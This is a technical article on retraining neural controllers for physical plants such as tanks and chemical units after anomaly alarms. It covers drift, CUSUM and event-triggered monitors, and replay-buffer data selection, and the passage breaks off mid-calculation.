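# Retraining deployed neural controllers after anomaly alarms, and the risk of drift

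## Neural controllers and why they are retrained after deployment

A neural controller is a trained neural network that helps steer a physical system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant, a robot or an insulin pump. Control engineers call any such system the plant. Engineers normally train the network before it goes into service, but the plant keeps changing afterward. Some systems therefore retrain the network on records of its own operation, often after a monitor (a program that checks the measurements) has raised an alarm. Retraining can restore performance, but it can also leave the controller worse than before with no outward sign, and because the controller moves machinery, its mistakes have physical effects.

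### The closed loop

A water tank is enough to show the arrangement. Water enters through a valve at the top and drains through an opening at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, and the controller has to hold that level at, say, two metres by moving the valve. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) gives standard equations for two such tanks in series, and for a single tank they come down to

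A · dh/dt = c·u − k·√h

where h is the level, A the cross-sectional area of the tank, u the valve opening, c the inflow when the valve is fully open, and k a measure of how freely the water drains.

*Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Böttcher, 2025) distinguishes open-loop control, in which the input depends only on time, from closed-loop control, in which it depends on the system's current state. A timer on the valve would be open-loop, while a controller that reads the sensor is closed-loop. When the controller moves the valve, the level changes and becomes its next measurement, so its errors affect the data it later receives.

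At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady in a distillation tower while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* lists weather-related temperature changes among the reasons the existing control software could not do this. A learned controller took over in 2022 and has run for more than four years. It uses a kernel method, not a neural network. Yokogawa, ENEOS's partner in the project, also sponsored the Control Global article. Even so, the controller has a long record in a working plant, while most results in the field come from simulation.

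### Two kinds of neural controller

A neural network can produce the action itself, taking the level and the target as inputs and returning a valve opening. In *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control*, Kiš and Klaučo (2019) trained such a network to control a simulated reactor by copying the actions of a conventional controller.

A neural network can also predict how the plant will behave and leave the choice of action to a separate calculation, commonly model predictive control. This method uses the predictions to find the sequence of actions with the best expected result over a short period ahead. The controller carries out only the beginning of that sequence, then takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation. In *Deep Operator Neural Network Model Predictive Control* (2025), a network trained on 8,000 samples supplied the predictions for a benchmark process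 of four connected tanks. Each action took about 0.17 seconds to compute, well within the five seconds between measurements.

Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, call the two designs direct and indirect neural control. The tank equation shows the difference. To make the level rise at a rate r, the valve opening has to be

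u = (A·r + k·√h) / c

In the direct design, the network learns this whole expression. In the indirect design, it estimates the unknown parts, the drainage k·√h and the valve strength c, and the rest is calculated with ordinary arithmetic. Emami and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically very similar, but they differ in what their operating records provide for retraining. In the indirect design, the predicted level can be compared with the level the sensor reports a moment later (the gap is the residual), so each record contains its own correct answer. A direct controller's records show how it set the valve, which may not be how it should have set it.

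Networks that make predictions are also used for slower decisions. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a plant that separates methane from carbon dioxide with a solid sorbent, which holds the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. Their network predicts the purity and yield that given operating settings will produce, and an optimiser searches for the best settings. The network does not control the valves from second to second.

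### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. There may be a few hundred of them or many millions. Training needs a loss, a single figure for how badly the network is doing; for a network that predicts the tank, the average squared difference between predicted and measured levels will serve. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way and repeats:

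new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Too large a step size can make learning diverge. Suppose there is one weight w and the loss is (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, and approaches 2. With a step size of 1.25, it jumps to 5, then to −2.5, and gets further away each time. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, shows that the step size of a controller that learns while running must stay below 2 divided by the greatest curvature of the loss, which is 2/2 = 1 in this example. The derivation assumes that a conventional controller keeps the plant stable and that the plant settles much faster than the weights move. The curvature is hard to compute on a running machine, so Lippi capped the size of the gradient instead. When he removed the cap in simulation, the network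 overreacted to passing disturbances and the simulated joint chattered.

Fine-tuning is training that starts from the current weights. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, contrast it with retraining from scratch, which discards the old weights and needs more data and computing time. But fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data.

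### Why a fixed controller stops fitting

Wear is the most obvious cause. As scale builds up in the tank's drain, k falls. If the valve setting stays the same, the level settles at h = (c·u/k)², so a 10 per cent drop in k raises it by 23 per cent. In *Towards lifelong learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for control design*, Bonassi, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how a small change in a simulated chemical reactor affected a network trained to predict its behaviour. When they lowered one reaction constant by 3 per cent, the network's average squared error rose about 22-fold. Nearly all of the increase came from errors in two chemical concentrations. The error in the liquid level did not change, so a monitor that checked only the level would not have raised an alarm.

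Even steady wear produces an uneven decline in performance. In a simulation by Rebello and colleagues, a plant's sorbent lost half its capacity at a constant rate while the settings stayed fixed. Methane purity fell by 0.9 percentage points over the first 15 per cent of capacity lost and by 6.4 points over the last 15 per cent. The original training data seldom reveal this kind of change because, according to Hammond and colleagues, the records usually cover too short a time for it to develop, and sensor noise hides it within that time.

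Operating conditions also change. The plant may receive a different raw material, or its owners may want to run the tank at a level never used before. Bonassi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from slow wear, because a network of the original size may be unable to represent the new behaviour, and the remedy may be to train a larger network from scratch.

A change in a sensor can look exactly like a change in the plant. If the tank's level sensor slips ten centimetres down its mounting, the water behaves as before, but every reading is wrong. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot's loose camera mount, which calls for repair and recalibration. It warns that retraining on every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. In the tank, a network retrained on the bad readings would learn to match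 them, so the residual would vanish while the level was still ten centimetres out.

Some controllers never fitted their plants in the first place, because their training data had gaps. Rebello and colleagues trained their network on about 6,000 simulated operating points, all with the same feed gas and fresh sorbent. The network's inputs included neither the gas composition nor the sorbent's condition, so it could not distinguish between plants that differed only in those respects, and further training on the same points could not have helped.

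Lippi argues that deployment itself also makes the training data unrepresentative, from the first day of service, because the network drives the plant into states that the earlier controller seldom visited. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) describes such a case in flow control, where a network that estimated the flow from wall sensors did well on recorded data but then destabilised the control loop. The system came close to its intended performance only after the network's output was constrained and the network was then retrained on data from the closed loop.

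### Once through the retraining loop

Retraining after an alarm has five steps: the alarm, data selection, the weight update, a check, and the return to service. Rebello and colleagues ran all five after the carbon dioxide in their simulated feed gas rose suddenly from 40 to 50 per cent.

Methane purity was 92.3 per cent before the change and fell below the required 90 per cent within two cycles. The monitor added up the shortfall cycle by cycle, but it excluded the first 15 cycles and then required the condition to hold for five in a row. The alarm therefore came after 21 cycles, when purity had fallen to 76.9 per cent.

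The old records described the wrong gas, so the researchers generated new data from 45 trial runs, varying the settings by up to 40 per cent around the current ones. Of these runs, 43 settled into a steady pattern. Such runs are quick in a simulation, but on a real unit with these cycle times they would take roughly a week, and much of that time would be spent making gas that could not be sold.

The update fine-tuned the network's roughly 600,000 weights at a low step size, using 32 of the 43 samples. The check was the network's error on the 11 held-back samples, which for purity fell from 9.3 percentage points to 0.9. The training procedure also used those 11 samples to decide when to halve the step size, so they were not a wholly independent test.

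When the optimiser returned to service, it used the new network to choose new settings. Purity dipped below the limit for four cycles and then settled at 90.3 per cent, compared with the 92.2 per cent the network had predicted. The optimiser had aimed two points above the limit as a precaution, and the prediction error used up nearly all of that margin.

A retrained network can do well on held-back samples and still control the plant poorly. In the sorbent-ageing experiment, Rebello and colleagues retrained the network in two ways, once on samples from a range of sorbent conditions and once on samples from the final condition only. The purity errors on held-back samples were close, at 0.57 and 0.51 percentage points respectively. At the end of the ageing, however, the plant's purity was 92.6 per cent with the second network but 88.6 per cent with the first, which broke the specification.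 The first network's held-back samples came from the same mixed range as its training samples, so its error was a poor guide to how it would perform in the final condition.

### Continuous, event-triggered and scheduled updates

Authors use the phrase "online learning" for three different practices, which is a fair source of confusion.

Continuous online adaptation makes a small weight update at every or almost every time step while the controller runs. Lippi's simulated joint, whose network learned from one sample at a time, followed its intended path better than it did with a frozen network. NASA and Boeing ran the best-known flight tests, using a modified F-15B fighter. According to Emami and colleagues, the aircraft flew with pre-trained networks in 1999 and with networks that updated in flight from 2003, though the flight controls did not yet make full use of what the networks had learned.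 Between 2006 and 2008, an adapting network contributed to the commands and improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. With faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, which the pilot's corrections helped to sustain.

Event-triggered retraining starts only when there is a sign of trouble, as in the gas-separation plant. *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (2019), which concerns a statistical model rather than a neural network, argues for this approach because updates at fixed intervals keep adding data indefinitely, even when the model doesn't need it, and the computation required for each update grows steeply with the amount of data.

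Scheduled retraining happens at regular intervals. Bonassi and colleagues updated their reactor model each time a fixed number of time steps had passed, which cut the error from the changed constant by 77 per cent. In *Deep Model Predictive Control with Online Learning for Complex Physical Systems* (2019), each update used 25 seconds of new data, and the tracking error fell quickly.

The choice of when to retrain affects safety as well as cost. Continuous adaptation leaves no time to test new weights before they are used. Scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining leave time for testing, but they replace one controller with another, and *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) notes the well-known result that switching between individually stable controllers can make the plant unstable. Scheduled retraining makes these switches even when nothing is wrong.

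### Three senses of drift

Plant drift is a gradual change in the plant or its surroundings, such as the scale building up in the tank's drain. Bonassi and colleagues call it "parameter drift", where the parameters are the plant's physical constants. Hammond and colleagues call it "parametric drift".

Here, parameter drift means that the network's weights move away from good values during adaptation while the visible error stays small. Suppose the tank stays at two metres for a month and the network keeps adapting. Many combinations of weights predict "two metres" equally well, and sensor noise pushes the network from one to another while the residual stays tiny. When an operator then asks for three metres, the predictions are useless.

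Behaviour drift is a gradual worsening in the controller's behaviour that accumulates over one or more updates. If the check accepts any new version that holds the tank's level within two centimetres of the previous version's, ten updates could each raise the level by one centimetre and pass, leaving the tank ten centimetres too full.

In a safety-critical system (one whose failure can injure people or wreck equipment), an unnoticed error does damage for as long as it lasts. A tank kept ten centimetres too full may cause no trouble until a surge arrives that the lost space would have absorbed. An alarm at least gives operators the chance to intervene or switch to a simpler, verified backup controller. ENEOS planned for errors that its learned controller would not signal. Control Global reports that fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns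 stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off at any time.

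## How a monitor decides that retraining is needed

### Thresholds and running sums

The simplest monitor sounds an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the noise in the water tank's level sensor has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the alarm sounds when a reading is more than 3 cm too high. Noise alone will trigger it about once in 740 readings, or twice a day at one reading a minute. A sudden rise of 4 cm will trigger it almost at once. But if scale in the drain raises the level by only 1 cm, the average wait for an alarm is 44 readings. An operator who sees one isolated reading over the limit may well dismiss it as noise.

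A running sum handles small, lasting shifts better. Quality engineers have used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, since the 1950s. It takes the same residuals as input and adds up the amount by which they exceed a small allowance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − d)

Here r(t) is the latest residual and d is the allowance, usually half the shift that the engineers want to catch. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit L. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a long run of low readings from building up a credit that would hide a later rise. A second sum with the signs reversed catches a level that is too low. With d = 0.5 cm and L = 4 cm, a run in which the level shifts upward at the fourth reading might go like this:

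| Reading | Residual (cm) | S (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No reading in this run came near the simple threshold's 3 cm limit. The monitor in the gas-separation study worked similarly, by adding up purity shortfalls.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can compute a residual only when a measurement arrives. Some plants rely on a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity the laboratory measures only occasionally, so between laboratory results there is no measurement to compare with the estimate. In the Control.com forum thread *How do you know when a soft sensor / inferential model*, one contributor warned that the dangerous case is usually a plausible prediction outside the range in which engineers have validated the model, and advised watching the health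 of the input sensors and the distance from the training data as well as the residuals. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it agrees with learning theory. Dietterich (2025), in a talk on machine learning for safety engineering, points out that the theory gives only statistical guarantees, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The error can be arbitrarily large if the plant spends its time in a region that the training data covered poorly.

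A test for unfamiliar inputs therefore looks at what goes into the network and ignores what comes out. One common version measures the distance from the centre of the training data, allowing for the way the inputs vary together. For two inputs, the formula is

distance² = (z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs' deviations from their training averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the tank's level averaged 2 m in training with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the valve averaged 50 per cent open with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9. A level of 2.3 m with the valve 53.75 per cent open is 1.5 standard deviations up on both counts, and its distance is 1.5. The same level with the valve only 46.25 per cent open has a distance of 6.7, although neither number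 is unusual by itself. The tank would settle at that combination if scale had cut the drainage constant k by about 14 per cent. If the training data follow a normal distribution, an alarm limit of 3 would flag about 1 per cent of them.

Another version trains several networks from different starting weights and raises an alarm when their predictions disagree. Both versions can misjudge whether retraining is needed, because a network can control the plant well on an unfamiliar input and badly on a familiar one.

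### The aircraft-taxiing detector

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a classifier to predict failure of the whole system directly. They used a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxied at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a wing-mounted camera's image, and a short formula turned these estimates into a steering command.

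To label their training images, the researchers laid a grid of about a million positions and headings over the runway, rendered the camera image at each point and recorded the resulting steering command. From these commands they computed the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds. They did this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, then drew 20,000 random states from each. They labeled an image anomalous if its state lay inside the tube. The trained classifier took a single camera image, returned a probability of failure and raised an alarm if failure was the more probable label.

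The test images were taken at five airports at 5 pm, an hour not included in the training data. Depending on the airport, the classifier flagged between 90.3 and 97.4 per cent of the images that led to failure. Two of the airports, San Francisco and Newark, were also not in the training data. The rate was lowest at San Francisco, but the classifier did better at Newark than at two of the three training airports.

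Many of the misses lay near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes. Others involved yellow runway lines, which confused TaxiNet. No runway in the training data had them, so the classifier had never learned to associate them with failure. Gupta and colleagues concluded that such a detector needs continual updates of its own.

They also tried two simpler monitors. One flagged images on which TaxiNet's estimates were far off. It raised alarms in states from which the aircraft recovered anyway, and it missed states where a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the error limit did not fix this. The other monitor ran five copies of TaxiNet and flagged disagreement between them, but the copies agreed on a wrong answer in some failing states and disagreed in some safe states near the centre. A large prediction error is therefore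 neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, so it is not a reliable trigger for retraining on its own.

The researchers responded to alarms by slightly reducing the aircraft's speed at each flagged image. In one test case, the share of states that ended in failure fell from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent. They also retrained TaxiNet on the flagged images, and in a preliminary trial the retrained network kept the aircraft on the runway from a starting point where the original had failed.

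The 2023 detector judged each image separately, using failure regions that the researchers had computed in advance. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, tested a monitor that recomputes a related region while the plant runs. The simulated plant was far simpler than an aircraft, with a single quantity x to hold near zero:

x(t+1) = 1.08·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Left alone, x grows by 8 per cent a step. The controller counters with u = −0.5x, but the actuator's strength b repeatedly fades from 1 to between 0.045 and 0.075 and then recovers. The monitor estimates b from recent data. It then calculates the share of the range from −0.75 to 0.75 in which x would remain inside that range at the next step, even under the worst disturbance allowed for (0.08):

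share = min(1, 0.67 / (0.75·|1.08 − 0.5b|))

The alarm sounds when this share falls below 95 per cent. With these constants, that happens when the estimate of b drops to about 0.28. The controller doesn't lose stability until b drops to 0.16, so there is time to act.

Over 64 runs of 18,000 steps each, the monitor raised an alarm an average of 83 steps before performance failed, compared with 6 steps for a monitor that tracked the trend in recent performance. An alarm switched control to a backup controller and did not start any retraining. Switching when the new monitor raised an alarm gave a performance score of 0.994, about the best attainable. Waiting for performance to drop before switching gave 0.458, no better than never switching, which gave 0.460. The comparison favours the new monitor because it had the plant's equation except for b, and the other monitors did not. Even so, the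 result shows that a performance-based alarm may be of little use when the plant deteriorates faster than the performance average can register.

### Event-triggered learning

In event-triggered learning, the monitor uses the time between messages to decide whether retraining is needed. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control*, developed the method for machines that share a crowded network. A sender measures the state of a plant for a receiver elsewhere, and both predict that state with the same model. At every step the sender compares the prediction with the actual state and transmits only when the difference reaches a limit δ. Both then reset their prediction to the actual state.

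The gap between two messages is therefore the time the prediction error takes to grow from zero to δ. If the model is perfect, only random noise drives that growth, and the researchers can calculate how long the gaps should last on average. A wrong model adds further error, so the total usually reaches δ sooner and messages become more frequent. The gaps are also easier to test than the raw measurements, which may have many dimensions and depend on one another from step to step. Each gap is a single number, and the gaps are independent because every message resets the error to zero.

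The trigger compares two averages. The observed average comes from the last N gaps, and the expected average comes from simulating the model thousands of times and recording how long the error takes to reach δ. Learning starts when

|observed average − expected average| ≥ κ

Chance alone will produce some difference, even with a perfect model. A concentration inequality limits how often that difference can be large. Solowjow and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to N independent values between 0 and a maximum τ:

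probability that the difference reaches κ ≤ 2·exp(−2Nκ²/τ²)

The sender guarantees the maximum by transmitting after time τ at the latest. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability η, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for the threshold:

κ = τ·√(ln(2/η) / 2N)

With the settings of the 2018 simulation (τ = 3.5 seconds, N = 2,000 and η = 5 per cent), this comes to 0.11 seconds. But the researchers had estimated the expected average from 10,000 simulated gaps, so they allowed for error in that estimate and used a threshold of 0.23 seconds. In *Event-triggered Learning* (2019), Solowjow and Trimpe derived a tighter formula, which gives 0.12 seconds for the same settings.

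Solowjow and colleagues also tested the method on hardware, a motorised cart that balances a pole. The manufacturer's model was good enough that no learning started at first. After 240 seconds they fixed weights to the top of the pole, and the gaps between messages shortened. The system relearned its model, and the observed gaps then closely matched the expected ones. A conventional controller balanced the pole throughout, so the outdated model caused extra messages but did not endanger the balance.

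A monitor that checks only the average time between messages can miss a wrong model. Solowjow and Trimpe constructed a model that overestimated both the noise and the plant's tendency to return to rest. The two errors cancelled, so the expected average gap between messages almost equalled the observed one, although a correct model would have doubled the gap. Their second trigger, which did detect the wrong model, compares the whole distribution of gaps. For every length of time, it calculates the fractions of observed and simulated gaps that are shorter, and it starts learning if the two fractions ever differ by more than a set limit. With 10,000 gaps of each kind and a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, the limit is 1.9 percentage points.

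Longer gaps between messages can also be a bad sign. In another simulation, the sender used a filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, but the filter's model set the sensor noise too high. The filter therefore gave the measurements too little weight. Its estimates stayed close to the model's predictions while both moved away from the true state, so the sender sent fewer messages as the tracking got worse.

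Beuchert, Solowjow and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems*, adapted the method to a motion sensor on a walking person's foot, of the kind that guides a muscle-stimulating prosthesis. Their trigger reacts only when the gaps between messages are too short, which suits the goal of saving messages but would have missed the faulty filter. They also set a minimum holding time, so learning begins only after evidence of a mismatch has persisted at every check for 0.35 seconds, about a third of a stride. This keeps the system from learning a stumble or fitting its new model to a real change that is still under way. The earlier cart-pole experiment used the same kind of delay, set to 120 seconds.

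Beuchert and colleagues tested the system on about 30 minutes of recorded walking that included changes of speed and slope and several imitated gait disorders. With learning, the system sent less than 30 per cent of the measurements, compared with 50 per cent without it, and the average error stayed below one degree in both cases.

These studies used comparatively simple models rather than neural networks, but the trigger does not depend on the learning method. Hoeffding's inequality limits its false alarms only if the model is perfect, and a neural network model of a real plant never is. As N grows, κ shrinks, and the trigger will eventually respond to errors too small to justify retraining. The inequality also does not limit how many harmful changes the trigger will miss.

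### False alarms against delay

Any of these monitors can produce fewer false alarms if its designer is willing to wait longer for the true ones. The tank shows the rate of exchange. For independent, normally distributed noise of 1 cm, standard calculations give these averages:

| Monitor | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a 1 cm rise | Readings to detect a 4 cm rise |
|---|---|---|---|
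| Single reading above 3 cm | 740 | 44 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 cm | 335 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 cm | 930 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

Raising the CUSUM limit from 4 to 5 cm makes false alarms almost three times less frequent and delays detection of a 1 cm rise by only two more readings. The single threshold detects a large jump slightly sooner than CUSUM but a small shift much later, so there is reason to run both monitors in a plant where both kinds of change may occur.

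The trade-off between false alarms and delay is harsher in event-triggered learning, because the system must average many gaps between communications. In a simulation by Solowjow and Trimpe, the model implied an average gap of 28.6 steps. The system waited for 300 gaps, which took 4,961 steps and averaged about 16.5 steps each. The difference of 12.1 steps exceeded the threshold of 7.9, which was enough to start learning. By the formula that sets the threshold, 127 gaps would have been enough, after about 2,100 steps. Requiring a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent would have raised this to 261 gaps and about 4,300 steps. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of gaps needed, so slow wear is hard to detect early.

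A 5 per cent false-alarm probability applies to each test, so a monitor that tests constantly can still raise many false alarms. Beuchert and colleagues calculated that at this setting one message in 20 would start a needless update even if the walker's gait never changed. In their application, a needless update wastes only a few transmitted numbers. Where learning requires a dedicated experiment, the plant must depart from normal operation to produce useful data, which took about 30 seconds in the 2018 simulation and could take days on a slow chemical plant.

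Triggers are usually paired with different learning methods, so it is hard to tell how much the trigger itself contributes. Malenfant ran a second experiment that separated the two, using a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image carried a small bright patch in one of ten positions. During the harmful phases, the patch's position nearly always indicated the digit, and the network began to rely on the patch instead of the handwriting. Every trigger started the same remedy, in which half of each training batch received patches in random positions, so only the timing differed. One trigger monitored ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of test images. The other checked whether the images that the network classified correctly were still classified correctly with the patch in each of the ten positions.

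Over 64 runs, the average score was 0.896 without any intervention, 0.938 with the accuracy trigger and 0.950 with the patch test. Applying the remedy at random times for the same total duration scored 0.928, so most of the benefit came from applying it at all, and better timing added a smaller but consistent amount. The patch test also took more work, since it needed ten versions of every test image and its designer had to know in advance which shortcut the network might learn. The experiment had no plant or feedback, so it may understate the value of timing for a controller when a late correction can let a machine leave its safe range.

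### One alarm, several causes

None of these triggers identifies the cause of the mismatch or danger it detects. Solowjow and colleagues use change detection to start learning, but they note that engineers mainly use it to find faults. The same statistical result can therefore lead one team to repair the machine and another to retrain the model. With the cart-pole, the researchers didn't have to choose between repair and retraining, because they had added the weights themselves.

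Suppose the tank's valve is held still and an alarm goes off because the sensor reads 2.1 m where the model predicts 2.0 m. An hour-long rainstorm may be adding water, the sensor may have shifted on its mounting and be reading 10 cm too high, scale may have narrowed the drain, or the measurement could be forged. Only the narrowed drain clearly calls for retraining. If the network is retrained on data from the storm, it will be wrong again once the rain stops, and if it is retrained on data from the shifted sensor, it will learn to reproduce the false reading.

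A holding time prevents the storm from triggering retraining if the storm is shorter than the holding time, but it adds its full length to the delay whenever retraining is needed. It does not help with the faulty sensor, because the shift in its readings persists. More data from the same operating point cannot distinguish the faulty sensor from a narrowed drain, because the two produce identical readings. A drain with k reduced by 2.4 per cent settles at a true level of 2.1 m, where it passes the same flow as a healthy drain at 2.0 m.

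The two faults can be told apart only when the tank moves to another level. At a reading of 0.5 m, the narrowed drain still passes 2.4 per cent less water than the model predicts. With the faulty sensor, the true level at that reading is 0.4 m, and the outflow is 10.6 per cent below the prediction. An operator could therefore find the cause by lowering the level and timing how fast the tank drains, or by dipping a measuring rod into the water. Either check is far less trouble than retraining on the wrong assumption, but an automatic trigger will do neither unless someone has designed it to.

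Lasting changes also vary. In *Improved Anomaly Detection in Data Affected by Sudden Changes in the Factory*, Sugihara lists new raw materials, replaced jigs (the fixtures that hold a workpiece) and altered equipment settings among the ordinary reasons why factory data stop matching what an AI system expects. Staff usually know about these changes in advance, so a monitor with access to the maintenance and production logs could rule out many false explanations. If the factory alternates between two materials, storing a model for each may make more sense than retraining at every switch.

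Beuchert and colleagues partly addressed this problem by making the response gradual. After an alarm, their system first adjusted only the length and timing of the walking cycle, which is enough if the person has merely sped up. It learned a new movement pattern only when the remaining error exceeded five degrees. A controller could similarly correct one or two physical constants before changing the network's weights. This limits the damage from a false alarm, although a faulty sensor can distort the constants as well as the network.

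Conventional fail-safe designs shut down when they detect an anomaly, so they don't have to diagnose it. Saito and colleagues propose a fail-soft design for plants that have to keep running. It looks for changes in the model's outputs as early signs that the inputs are leaving the training range, then corrects or retrains the model as needed without interrupting control. Because it watches the outputs, the monitor doesn't have to wait for a measurement that confirms the error. But a controller's outputs change both when the plant changes, as they should, and when a sensor fails. A mistaken diagnosis under a fail-safe design means lost production, but if a fail-soft design mistakes a shifted sensor for a changed plant, the network adapts to the false readings while it is still moving the valve.

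## Which stored data are used for retraining

Even when engineers are right to retrain a controller, they can make it worse by choosing the wrong data. False records teach the network incorrect plant behavior, and outdated records teach it how the plant used to behave.

### What a record contains and where its target comes from

A record for the water tank might hold the level, the valve opening and the level a minute later. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from numerical rewards instead of worked examples, a record usually holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state (*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, 2026). When no single set of readings describes the plant well enough, a record covering several time steps can. *A Unified Framework for Online Data-Driven Predictive Control with Robust Safety Guarantees* (Vahidi-Moghaddam,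 Chen and colleagues, 2023) predicts the next output from the last several inputs and outputs.

Training also needs a target, which is the output the network should have given. Nobody labels plant records by hand when a new one arrives every minute, so the target has to come from the record itself or from a separate calculation.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the next measurement as the target for a model that predicts the plant. A target for one unknown part of the plant can also be calculated from a record. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 m², the valve let in 50 litres during one minute, and the level rose by 1 cm, which is 20 litres. The other 30 litres must have drained, so 30 litres is the target for a network that estimates drainage. If either level reading was 1 cm out, that figure is wrong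 by 20 litres. Over an hour, the same reading error still changes the result by only 20 litres, while the total drained is about 1,800 litres.

*Integral Concurrent Learning* (Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon, 2015) takes the change measured over a period and subtracts the effect of the recorded inputs. Earlier methods needed the rate of change at each instant, and calculating it from noisy readings amplifies the noise. In 200 simulated trials, the average tracking errors for the two controlled quantities were 0.11 and 0.21 with the new method, compared with 0.25 and 0.67 with an earlier one.

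The records of a network that outputs the action itself contain no target action to train on, so Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues compute one with an optimiser. The optimiser uses a learned model of the plant to find the best action, so any error in that model carries over into the targets. Because this optimisation takes a lot of computing, a second learned model copies its solutions with less. They tested the method only in simulation, on a cart-pole and a car's powertrain.

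In reinforcement learning, part of the target comes from the network's own estimates. The network gives each action a value, the total reward it predicts will follow. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) gives the error on one record as

error = reward + γ · (best value in the next state) − (value of the recorded action)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network valued an action at −10, and the record shows a reward of −1 followed by a state worth −8. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 − 7.2 = −8.2, and the error is 1.8. The figure of −8 is itself an estimate, so a network with poor values trains toward poor targets.

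Some tasks offer no automatic target. In image classification, for example, the next camera image does not reveal what the last one showed. *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers that must adapt in service. It assumes that correct labels are available and leaves the problem of obtaining them to later work.

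### When old records mislead

A target that was correct when measured can be wrong a year later. If scale has narrowed the tank's drain since then, the old record shows the water falling faster than it would now at the same level and valve opening.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much weight old records deserve in the simplest case, the estimation of a single constant. The old records are numerous, so their average contains little noise, but it is wrong by M, the amount by which the constant has changed. The new records are right on average but few. The expected squared error is smallest when

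weight on old average = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

where σ is the noise in one record and n_old and n_new are the numbers of records. Suppose there are 1,000 old records and 10 new ones, and each gives the tank's drainage constant with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the constant has not changed, the old average should get 99 per cent of the weight. After a change of 1 per cent it should get 90 per cent, after 3 per cent about half, and after 10 per cent only 9 per cent. If the engineers can only pool all the records or use the new ones alone, pooling is better until the constant has changed by about 3.2 per cent.

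A model trained on outdated records can report low uncertainty even when its predictions are wrong. Iten and colleagues analysed Gaussian processes, statistical models that report an uncertainty with each prediction. They proved an upper limit on the model's error with two parts, a multiple of the reported uncertainty and a multiple of the total change in the plant over the period the records cover. Keeping more old records shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. Because the reported uncertainty doesn't include the second part, a monitor that relies on it can miss errors caused by outdated records.

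Iten and colleagues also ran a hardware test with a radio-controlled car that had to swing round and park. They gradually reduced its maximum throttle from the 14th attempt onward. After 30 attempts, a controller that cleared its stored records at regular intervals could still park the car, but one that kept every record could not.

### Rules for drawing from the store

Training usually draws from a replay buffer, a store of past records with a fixed capacity. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) describes the typical version, in which a full buffer drops its oldest record to make room for a new one, and each training batch is drawn uniformly at random from the stored records. If the capacity is small, the network trains only on a recent window of records. The paper adds a second, long-term store for selected records, so that old records are not discarded just because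 of their age.

A uniform draw from a large buffer dilutes new information. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000,000 old records and an anomaly has added 500. A batch of 64, the set used for one weight update, will contain on average

64 × 500 / 1,000,500 ≈ 0.03

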